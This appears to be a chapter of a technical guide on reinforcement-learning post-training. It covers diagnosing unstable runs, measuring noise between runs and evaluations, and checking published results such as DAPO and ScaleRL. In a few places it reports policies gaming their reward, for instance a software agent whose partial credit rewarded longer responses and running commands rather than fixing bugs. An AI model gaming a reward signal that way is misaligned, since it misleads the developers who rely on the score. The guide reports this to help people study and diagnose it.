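If the reward has several components, each needs to be plotted separately. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In one run, the total reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward also gave credit for using retrieved text and for efficient searching, and those components had risen.

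The curve for a single reward component can be ambiguous. If the format reward reaches 1 while accuracy stays at 0, the policy may have learned only the format, or the checker may be failing to recognize correct answers. Reading ten responses is usually enough to tell which.

### What the other signals mean

*Groups with signal* are sets of responses to the same prompt that include both right and wrong answers. A fall in their share suggests that the policy has become too certain, but the share also falls when the policy masters its training problems. Counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately distinguishes the two cases. A model can still learn when the share is low. Verma reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics had zero loss on 70% of its steps and learned steadily from the rest.

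*Length and truncation.* Responses that grow longer while accuracy stays flat suggest a bias in how the loss averages over tokens. The same pattern appears when the policy has stopped producing the end-of-text token, or when it needs more reasoning for harder problems. For agents, it also helps to plot the number of turns, which rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell in four failed variants of the search agent.

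Low entropy can mean collapse or successful learning. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on tasks with more than 75 tool calls, counts a fall in entropy as collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has stopped rising. Verma came to a similar rule after stopping a mixture-of-experts run because its entropy was low. When the run was resumed, it reached the best held-out score of the methods compared.

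Low entropy may also have causes outside the RL settings. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that a checkpoint fine-tuned for 5.8 epochs lost 64% of its entropy by step 150 of GRPO, 2.7 times the loss of one fine-tuned for one epoch. Its warning threshold, an entropy below 0.18 before RL, is based only on Qwen models. Numerical mismatch is another possible cause, since entropy fell more slowly when Dong and colleagues corrected for the mismatch with truncated importance sampling.

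*Ratio extremes and gradient norm.* The largest importance ratios show which tokens could dominate an update. A spike in the gradient norm can come from a few extreme ratios or from a masking error that lets the wrong tokens into the loss. A norm near zero usually means the groups contain no learning signal.

The gradient norm can show that a run has failed even when the KL divergence looks healthy. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose policy changed drastically at step 20 of its fifth round of training. Afterwards, all four responses to each prompt were nearly identical, the policy loss was exactly 0, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. The KL penalty still had a gradient, so it pulled the policy back, and the divergence fell from 0.74 to 0.055. This was the lowest final value of all five rounds, so someone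 watching only the KL curve would have concluded that the run had recovered.

*Disagreement between the engines.* A growing gap between sampling and training probabilities can come from rounding, or from a sampler still using old weights. Verma lists a TRL bug in which the sampler does not receive the new weights after waking from sleep mode. The reward never moves and no error appears. A KL estimate from the training engine alone can't detect either problem, as the flat KL curve in the VeXact experiments showed.

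If an independent held-out score falls while the training reward rises, the policy may be exploiting the reward. The same divergence appears when training and evaluation use different chat templates. In that case, format errors are common in evaluation but absent in training.

### Why averages can miss the problem

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a failure in agents that use tools. The average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed stable while a small share of tokens, which came after tool calls, developed extreme probability ratios.

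The proposed explanation is that tools return text the policy would not have written, so the policy has to continue from unfamiliar contexts. In those contexts, the reference policy may give very low probabilities to the tokens the policy chooses, and dividing by a very low probability produces a large ratio. As training goes on, more of the tokens come after tool calls, so more of the update depends on these large ratios.

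An average can hide this. Suppose a batch has 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 follow a tool call. A hundred of those 1,000 have a ratio of 20, and every other token in the batch has a ratio of 1.

| Measure | All tokens | Tokens after tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio | 0 | 3.0 |

The mean ratio over all tokens has risen by only 2%, but the hundred extreme tokens account for 29% of the sum of squared ratios, a sum that largely determines the variance of the gradient. Even the 95th percentile misses these tokens unless the software computes it separately for tokens after tool calls. PPO's clip doesn't remove them all, because a token with a ratio of 20 and a negative advantage keeps its full weight.

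Microsoft plotted this percentile separately for contexts with tool calls and text-only contexts. It grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. Constraining the tools' outputs suppressed the growth, which supports the proposed explanation. Larger batches reduce ordinary sampling noise but don't remove the cause, so they may only delay the failure.

Another measure of the same problem is the *effective sample size*:

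$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of token $i$. In the example it is about 74,000, so the batch is worth roughly three quarters of its nominal size. Microsoft treats this only as supporting evidence, because the value depends on the batch structure and the window over which the software computes it.

The published experiments were small and short, and they show a pattern but don't establish a threshold. The explanation also needs care when applied to PPO and GRPO, because its formula divides by the reference policy's probability, while their importance ratio divides by the probability under the policy that sampled the token. A team should therefore log both ratios separately. This failure is less likely when tool outputs are short and have a fixed format, so in that case a team should check the more common causes first.

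### From symptom to test

The last column gives a test whose result should differ between the likely causes.

| Symptom | First check | Discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward never moves | Sample responses; share of groups with both right and wrong answers | Train on a small task the model can partly solve. If it learns, suspect the original task or reward; if not, suspect the software or settings |
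| Reward rises, held-out score falls | Reward components; format errors in evaluation | Score the training responses independently. If that score falls too, suspect the reward; if it rises, suspect overfitting or the evaluation |
| Entropy falls and reward levels off | Entropy before the first update; all-right and all-wrong groups | Restart once with a mismatch correction and once with a higher upper clip limit |
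| Entropy rises and text becomes incoherent | Entropy bonus; upper clip limit | Restart with only the bonus removed |
| Length grows, accuracy doesn't | Lengths of right and wrong responses; share truncated | Restart with only the loss averaging changed |
| Gradient norm spikes | Tokens with the most extreme ratios; loss mask | Recompute the gradient without those tokens, then run the same batch through an earlier checkpoint |
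| Gradient norm falls to nearly zero | Whether responses in a group are identical | Sample at a higher temperature. If rewards now vary, the policy has become too certain; if not, suspect the task or checker |
| Engines disagree more and more | Version of the weights in the sampler | Reload the weights and score the same responses again. If the gap closes, the weight transfer was failing |
| An agent collapses while the averages look normal | Log-ratio percentiles before and after tool calls | Restart with shorter tool outputs in a fixed format |

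### A search agent that collapsed, then exploded

Verma tried five ways of controlling entropy in the search agent. In version 1, which had no control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, the responses in each group became alike, and learning stalled.

Version 2 rewarded the policy for high entropy. The bonus was too large, so entropy exploded and the text became incoherent. Version 3 used a smaller bonus and also failed, but the book's tables are inconsistent about whether entropy exploded more slowly or began to collapse again. Verma argues that the pressure towards collapse changes during training, so a constant bonus that is right at step 50 may be too weak or too strong later.

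Version 4 dropped the bonus and raised the upper clip limit, which only delayed the collapse. Version 5 kept a raised limit of 0.28 and added *Clip-Cov*. This method computes a covariance term for each token,

$$c_i=(p_i-\bar p)(A_i-\bar A)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $A_i$ is its advantage, and the bars denote batch averages. A high value usually means that the token is already likely and the update would make it likelier still. Clip-Cov drops the gradient of the tokens with the highest values. At Verma's setting of 0.0002, that is 20 tokens in a batch of 100,000. Entropy oscillated, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750 without collapsing or exploding.

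The sequence provides reasonable evidence against a constant entropy bonus, but weaker evidence for Clip-Cov. According to one table, version 5 combined Clip-Cov with a reward that credits good search behaviour only when the answer is correct, so the reward may also have helped. Entropy also did not collapse in a run without Clip-Cov, although accuracy was erratic. Clip-Cov may therefore have improved learning without being what prevented the collapse. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because two later evaluations of version 5 gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%.

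### Software-engineering runs that were stable but did not learn

Verma also trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix real software bugs, using about 280 problems from SWE-bench. The model issued commands in a sealed environment, and the project's tests determined whether it had fixed the bug.

| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Plain GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps; responses shrank to about four tokens |
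| SW2 | Clip-Cov and a KL penalty | The run survived |
| SW3 | Stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty, new learning rate | Stable entropy but falling reward; a length bias appeared |
| SW4 | Per-response loss averaging and partial credit | First stable reward, then overfitting |
| SW5 | More problems, constant learning rate | Collapse at steps 18–22 |
| SW6 | Lower, decaying learning rate; stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty; at most 10 turns | Stable to step 146, with no new bugs solved |

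Verma attributes the collapse of SW1 to symmetric clipping on a task with almost no successes. But SW1's learning rate was $10^{-5}$, ten times the usual value for training all the weights. According to an appendix to the same book, this rate makes small models collapse at around step 30. The learning rate is therefore at least as plausible a cause, and the later versions don't separate the two.

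Most versions changed several things at once, although one chapter presents each as a single change. In SW4, for example, Verma introduced per-response averaging to remove a length bias, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that this form of averaging causes one. SW4 also added partial credit, so its better reward curve is no evidence that the averaging helped.

By the end of SW6, entropy was 0.296 and the average reward was 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 at step 16. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The partial credit rewarded long responses, running commands, producing output and changing files. Rewards now varied within groups, which produced a gradient, but it favoured responses that did more of these things over responses that came closer to a fix. A team that measured the learning signal by the variation in total reward would have seen nothing wrong. Counting the groups that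 contained both passing and failing fixes would have shown how little the policy could learn about repairing software.

Verma concludes that a model of this size solves too few of these bugs for RL on test results to work. That may be right, but misdirected partial credit and too few training problems would produce the same flat curve. These post-mortems come from one practitioner working with small models, at most eight GPUs per machine and few random seeds. They are useful for hypotheses and warning signs, but their numerical thresholds need checking on each new setup.

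### Isolating a cause by restarting

Once the logs have reduced the possible causes to two or three, a team can test them from a saved checkpoint.

1. Choose a checkpoint from before the earliest abnormal signal, which may be well before the reward fell. Restore the optimiser's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data as well as the weights. Resetting the optimiser would itself be a change.
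2. Restart without changing anything. If the run fails again, the fault is reproducible. If it survives, chance plays a part, and a single successful fix will prove little.
3. Restart with the prompts in a different order. If the failure moves with a particular batch, inspect that batch. If it happens at the same step with other prompts, look at the weights or the schedule.
4. Change one suspected cause per restart, and repeat both the changed and unchanged versions with several seeds.

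The repeats matter because a useless change can look effective. If the unchanged run survives half of its restarts, a run with a useless change has a 50% chance of surviving one restart and a 12.5% chance of surviving three in a row. The chance of surviving five in a row is about 3%.

A fix may also fail because it starts from too late a checkpoint. If Dong and colleagues are right that a biased objective steers the weights towards regions where the two engines disagree more, the damage may build up before the reward falls. A failed fix is therefore worth retrying from a much earlier checkpoint. If it works there, it may address the right cause but have been applied too late the first time.

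Rescuing a run and diagnosing it can require different restarts. *Long-MDR* returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restores the policy and optimiser, then raises the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate together. That is reasonable when the aim is to finish training, but a team would need to try each change separately to find out which one helped.

For SW1, the obvious test is to rerun the first 30 steps twice, once with only the learning rate lowered to $10^{-6}$ and once with only Clip-Cov added. For SW6, the better test is to train on a small set of bugs that the starting model fixes in 20% to 80% of its attempts, with a reward only for passing the tests. If the policy improves on those bugs, the software and optimiser can train it on this kind of feedback, and the most likely causes are the original problems or partial credit. If it doesn't, using a larger model or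 training for longer would be an inefficient way to find the fault. The small task should include tool calls and responses of realistic length, because faults in chat templates, masks and numerical precision may not appear without them.

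## Telling a real improvement from run-to-run noise

Suppose a stable run's final checkpoint scores three points above the baseline. The new recipe may be better, but chance can produce the same gap in two ways. *Evaluation noise* is the variation in score when a team tests the same checkpoint again. *Training noise* is the variation when the team runs the same recipe again and gets a slightly different model. More testing reduces evaluation noise, but measuring training noise requires more training runs.

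### How far a test score can move

One year of the AIME competition has 30 problems. If a model answers each problem once and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}=0.091$$

or about 9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. Part of this error comes from which answers the model happened to give, and part from which problems happened to be on the test. With $n$ problems, $k$ answers to each, and a probability $p_i$ of solving problem $i$,

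$$\text{SE}^2=\frac1n\left(\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\text{mean}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right)$$

If the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the variance between problems is 0.16 and the average variance within a problem is 0.09.

| Answers per problem | Error from the answers | Error from the problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 9.1 points |
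| 8 | 1.9 points | 7.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 32 | 1.0 point | 7.3 points | 7.4 points |

Repeated sampling removes most of the random variation in a model's answers, but it can't make 30 problems representative of mathematics in general. When two models are tested on the same problems, much of the error from the choice of problems cancels. Comparing the models problem by problem is therefore better than checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap, though neither this nor repeated sampling reduces training noise.

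Agents' scores are noisy even on much larger tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, using two agent programs and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the noise. With one of the agent programs at that setting, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With that much noise, two runs of the same model would differ by at least 3 points about a quarter of the time.

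### Gains in a model that never trained

A good control is to evaluate an untrained copy of the model as if it had been through training. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this with Qwen3-8B and found seven measurement faults, each of which could lead to a false conclusion. They counted the problems a model gains and loses, a common way to judge whether training has taught it anything new. When they took one greedy answer to each of 200 MATH-500 problems, the untrained model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between two tests. Much of this came from the server batching requests. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time cut changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

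Taking more answers per problem still left some false gains. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers for each AIME problem and counted a problem as newly reachable if the model never solved it in the first test but solved it at least once in the second. By this rule, the untrained model, tested twice, "reached" 7 of 25 problems, solving each only once. Requiring two right answers reduced that count to zero, but across all 110 ordered pairs of the study's eleven separate tests of the untrained model, the stricter rule still gave a false-gain rate of 5.8%.

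To solve this, they pooled the eleven tests into a baseline of 1,408 answers per problem and applied a significance test to each problem's change, correcting for multiple comparisons. When they held out each test of the untrained model in turn, they found no gains with this method. They also found that they needed nine tests of the untrained model to estimate the two-answer rule's false-gain rate reliably, and that four were too few.

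Other apparent faults came from the test conditions. After one model learned from a wordier teacher, the share of its responses that hit the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the most effective training method look like the most destructive. A safety test with ten prompts showed a 10-point drop in refusals that disappeared with 50 prompts. But some losses were real. One method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, yet the model failed 106 problems it had previously solved, compared with the 8 or so that the untrained model typically "lost".

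### Choosing the best checkpoint or seed

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. In the 30-problem example, all ten checkpoints take the same test, so their scores differ only through the error from sampling answers, which is 5.5 points. If every checkpoint's true score on that test is 50%, the best one will score about 58% on average. With 32 answers per problem, the overestimate falls to 1.5 points. A team can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

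The best seed's score overstates how well a recipe usually works, even on a fresh test. If training noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs is on average 2.3 points better than the recipe's mean. That advantage will persist on a new test because the model really is better. A team can still deploy that model, but others who use the recipe should expect a lower score, as with the lucky web-agent seed. Comparing the best of five runs of a new method with a single run of the baseline would favour the new method even if the two were identical.

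### Measured training noise

Few teams repeat their RL runs. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports three near-replicate runs from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training agents. All three started from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint and trained with RLOO on short Python problems. Their averages spanned 1.6 points on in-domain benchmarks (20.2% to 21.8%) and 2.0 points on out-of-domain ones (26.5% to 28.5%).

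The runs differed in setup as well as by chance. Raoof and colleagues exported the checkpoints at different steps and say that one run used a different learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$, but their appendix lists that rate for the headline run too. The spread also includes evaluation noise. When they tested the headline checkpoint twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks. The headline run later collapsed, its reward falling from a peak of about 0.51 to 0.13, so the two-point spread applies only to checkpoints saved before the collapse.

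This spread helps interpret the project's comparison of eight RL datasets, which used one run per dataset. The best dataset led the next by 4.3 points on the average of three benchmarks, which is probably more than noise. The datasets ranked third to seventh were within 1.1 points of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise itself. The in-domain averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but if the noise is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.4 to 5 points.

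Two other studies found larger variation across seeds, but they used supervised training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, keeping either those that matched the reference or those that matched the majority vote.

| Study | Training method | Result across three runs |
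|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues | RL with RLOO | Averages within 1.6 and 2.0 points |
| Khatri and colleagues | RL with CISPO | Fitted ceilings within 1.5 points either way |
| Xu and colleagues, reference answers | Supervised, LoRA | Gains of 5.6 to 6.9 points |
| Xu and colleagues, majority vote | Supervised, LoRA | Changes of +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised, LoRA | Scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 |

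The supervised results show that the seed can decide whether a method appears to help or hurt, but they don't measure the noise in RL. They also suggest that the noise may not be symmetric. The Greek run that scored 68.7 failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. If one run in three fails like this, the average of two good runs will overstate how well the method works. Xu and colleagues also ran a policy gradient with the majority vote as the reward. On the AIME comparison, it collapsed with all three seeds, after one, two and three updates, so the seed affected only the timing.

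### ScaleRL: comparing curves instead of scores

Even without noise, which of two recipes is better can depend on when the runs stop. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a way to predict which recipe will be better at a larger budget. They fit each run with the S-shaped curve from the first section, then compare the runs' ceilings, $R_{\max}$, separately from their efficiency, which depends on $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$.

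The fit leaves out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't yet follow the curve. The procedure fits the exponent for each combination of a ceiling between 0.45 and 0.80 and one of 100 midpoints, then keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. This S-shaped curve was chosen over the power law common in pre-training because it gives steadier predictions. On the longest run, a power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, and starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 0.74. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 from both starting points.

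They first tested individual choices on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Changing the loss from *DAPO*'s to GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling considerably. Computing the output layer in FP32 raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Loss averaging, advantage normalisation and the choice of training problems mainly affected efficiency. So did PipelineRL, an asynchronous system that loads new weights mid-response. The division isn't strict. PipelineRL also affects the ceiling, according to an appendix, and removing problems the policy had solved at least 90% of the time raised it when tested on its own.

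They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained it at larger scales. The table gives some of the fitted values.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Response limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
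| Larger mixture-of-experts model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger batch and the longer responses both raised the performance ceiling, but they took more than four times as much compute to reach half of the gain, so either would have looked like a mistake at a small compute budget.

Khatri and colleagues then did *leave-one-out* runs, each of which returned one choice to its baseline setting and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 hours of each run predicted the rest well. All the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, and the runs differed mostly in efficiency. Going back to *DAPO*'s loss, for example, lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. Removing the FP32 output layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though FP32 did help the mixture-of-experts model.

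The gain from 0.52 to 0.61 with FP32 therefore depends on the training setup. The early baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a ceiling fitted to an unstable run partly reflects that instability. FP32 may have helped that baseline so much because it fixed a problem that the rest of ScaleRL also reduces. Khatri and colleagues keep FP32 because it can still matter with another model or loss.

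The ScaleRL paper estimated run-to-run error by training its recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and the paper used 0.02 as the margin of error. Each validation score averages 16,000 answers, so chance variation in the answers adds at most 0.004, and most of the variation must come from training and curve fitting. The margin may be slightly too narrow for comparing two single runs, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by 0.03 if each ceiling can be off by 0.015 in either direction. The gain of 0.035 from the larger batch is just above that, although results on other benchmarks also favoured larger batches.

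The largest test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the batch size of 2,048. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the second half. This is good evidence that the recipe stays stable, but it is a fairly easy test of prediction because, by the fitted values, the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The pass rate had at most about 0.03 left to rise in the second half, so a prediction that it would barely change would also have been close.

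The curve can only rise, so it can't predict a collapse. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of responses cut off at the length limit was a better warning. At a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable when that share reached 10–15%. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

### Two recipes that change places

Here is an invented example of how a short comparison can pick the wrong recipe. Both recipes start at a pass rate of 0.30. Recipe A has a ceiling of 0.52, an exponent of 2 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Recipe B has a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 4,000. At 4,000 hours, their scores are

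$$R_A=0.30+\frac{0.52-0.30}{1+(2000/4000)^2}=0.476,\qquad R_B=0.30+\frac{0.61-0.30}{1+4000/4000}=0.455$$

| GPU-hours | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.476 | 0.455 |
| 8,000 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 16,000 | 0.517 | 0.548 |

A team that stopped at 4,000 hours would choose A, and repeating the runs with more seeds would only make the team more confident in that choice. But between 4,000 and 8,000 hours, B gains 0.052 and A gains 0.031, a warning that A's lead may not last in longer runs. A is still the right choice if the team's real budget is 4,000 hours.

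### A minimum design for comparing two recipes

The number of seeds depends on the training noise and the smallest difference worth detecting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for 90% power at the 5% significance level:

$$n\ge2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeds per recipe, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\Delta$ is the true difference. With $\sigma=1$ point, detecting a 3-point difference takes three seeds per recipe, and detecting a 2-point difference takes six. With the 4.4-point deviation in the Greek study, detecting a 3.2-point difference would take 40. These counts apply when $\sigma$ is known, so a team that estimates it from a few runs needs somewhat more seeds.

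A reasonable minimum is:

1. Before training, choose the main benchmark, the compute budget, the rule for picking a checkpoint and the smallest gain that would matter.
2. Give both recipes the same starting model, data and compute, and the same number of attempts at tuning.
3. Put the untrained model through the full evaluation at least twice, and more often if the claim concerns individual problems.
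4. Train each recipe with at least three seeds, and count collapsed runs as results.
5. Test every final model on the same problems with several answers to each, using problems that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. Report the share of truncated responses.
6. Compare the averages over seeds, give an interval for the difference, and publish every run's score.
7. Compare the recipes at half the budget as well as at the end. If the one that is behind is improving faster, extend both before making any claim about larger budgets.

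A team that can run each recipe only once should report the difference in scores as a single observation. If training noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 4 points about one time in six.

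## Reproducing published results

A reader can't choose a paper's seeds or test settings and has to work with whatever the authors released, which leaves four kinds of check.

- *Rerunning the released code* shows whether the authors' own scripts and data give the same result again.
- *Rebuilding from the paper*, as Huang and colleagues did for OpenAI's summarisation result, shows whether the written description is complete.
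- *Re-scoring released models* repeats the evaluation without the training, and shows how far a gain depends on the way the authors tested.
- *Testing the claim on another model* shows how general it is.

### DAPO: a rebuild and its reruns

DeepSeek reported a score of 47% on AIME 2024 after training the base model Qwen2.5-32B with RL. *DAPO* reports a score of only 30% after training the same base model with plain GRPO. It suggests that DeepSeek's report may have left out details that matter at this scale, and it cites several other groups that had similar trouble. It then adds changes in a fixed order until the score reaches 50%.

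The last column of the table shows the results members of DAPO's own team got when they later ran the released code. These results come from nano-verl's *Recipe* (2025), a hosted copy of the verl library's page on DAPO.

| Training setup | AIME 2024, paper | AIME 2024, reruns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported result | 47% | – |
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| Leave truncated responses out of the loss | 36% | – |
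| Raise the upper clip limit | 38% | – |
| Add a length penalty | 41% | 44% |
| Average the loss over tokens | 42% | 50% |
| Add dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% | 52% |

The length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 before the penalty, so one that is 18,432 tokens long earns 0.5.

The reruns roughly reproduced the result of the full recipe, but not the contribution of each change. In the paper, dynamic sampling added 8 points and token averaging added 1. In the reruns, they added 2 and 6. Together they added 9 points in the paper and 8 in the reruns, so a reader can have some confidence in the combined gain but very little in how much of it came from each change. Each row seems to be a single run, and the 44% run also used different GPUs and an older version of vLLM, which could account for part of token averaging's 6 points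 in the reruns.

Someone rebuilding DAPO from the paper alone would get at least two details wrong. The paper's table lists the filter for truncated responses as the first addition, but according to the verl page, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without it. The released code averages the loss over all the tokens in a minibatch, while the paper's formula averages it per prompt.

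Outside teams have also run DAPO. *FIPO* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, ran DAPO's code and data on the same 32-billion-parameter model as the baseline for a new method, and the baseline scored 50.0%. A team proposing a rival method has no reason to inflate the baseline's score, so this is good evidence that the release works. DAPO's advantage over GRPO varies on other models. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which also proposes a rival method, measured the chance of at least one right answer in 8 or 32 attempts. Averaged over seven benchmarks, DAPO beat GRPO by 1.3 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and by 4.4 with Qwen3-8B-Base.

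The DAPO team matched DeepSeek's score, but possibly by a different method, so its work doesn't show what DeepSeek did. The team trained on its own 17,000 problems, which it had rewritten so that every answer was an integer that a simple rule could check. It also claims to have needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but step count is a poor measure of compute here because dynamic sampling generates extra responses within each step.

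### Re-scoring released models

Rerunning DAPO takes 128 GPUs, but testing a released model takes one. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much a model's score varies when only the sampling seed changes. They tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

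The paper describes the variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but its results table gives standard deviations of mostly 2 to 7 points on AIME 2024. The larger figures in the description are probably gaps between the highest and lowest scores. Over 20 runs, that gap is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, so a gap of 15 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4, which fits the table.

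Single tests of larger models are just as unreliable. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested a released 32-billion-parameter model repeatedly on AIME 2024, and scores on single passes ranged from 60.0% to 80.0%. The first pass scored 63.3% and the second 80.0%. A paper that tested this model once before training and once after could therefore report a 17-point gain even if the training had no effect.

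Other test settings affected scores. Changing the sampling temperature moved them by up to 15 points. Running the same evaluation on five computing clusters moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds.

They then tested published models under one protocol, with the same software and GPU type, sampling settings tuned for each model, and ten runs on each small benchmark. The next table shows RL-trained models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

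| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their models, but these gains almost disappeared when the models were re-evaluated. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

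That verdict is a little harsh, because their opening figure compares the gains with the spread of single runs, which is about three times as wide as the uncertainty in a ten-run average. STILL-3's lead of 6 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain all of it. But 6 points is fewer than two problems out of 30, and on AIME 2025 the lead is only 1.7 points.

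RL did better when it started from base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three RL-trained versions scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. All three still scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which is available to download and scored 82.9%. On AIME 2024, two of the three versions gained 7 to 10 points over the base model, but on AIME 2025 all three stayed within about 2 points of it. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. The same pattern would also appear if the base model had seen the 2024 problems before RL began, because it was released before the 2025 competition and could not have seen those problems.

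A larger re-scoring found more favourable results. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, using eight answers per problem and the same length limits for both. Open-RS3 again showed no measurable change. But 16 of the 20 had trained with a length limit that their starting model rarely hit, and all 16 gave right answers more reliably on physics problems, by 3.2 points on average. The models had trained mainly on mathematics, so memorised training problems can't easily explain the improvement.

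Yang also found that a short length limit can exaggerate how much RL teaches a model. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from finishing more or fewer answers within the limit. On a set of problems where an RL model had done better at the 4,000-token limit, starting models scored 44% and RL models 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the RL models' scores on any test set, after subtracting the reverse cases. It therefore makes sense to compare a trained model with its starting model at or above the training length limit.

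### Understated baselines

A gain also looks too large if the untrained model's score is underreported. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared RL papers. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below Qwen's official figure or the one from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu also co-wrote. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was below the untrained model's score in a better evaluation.

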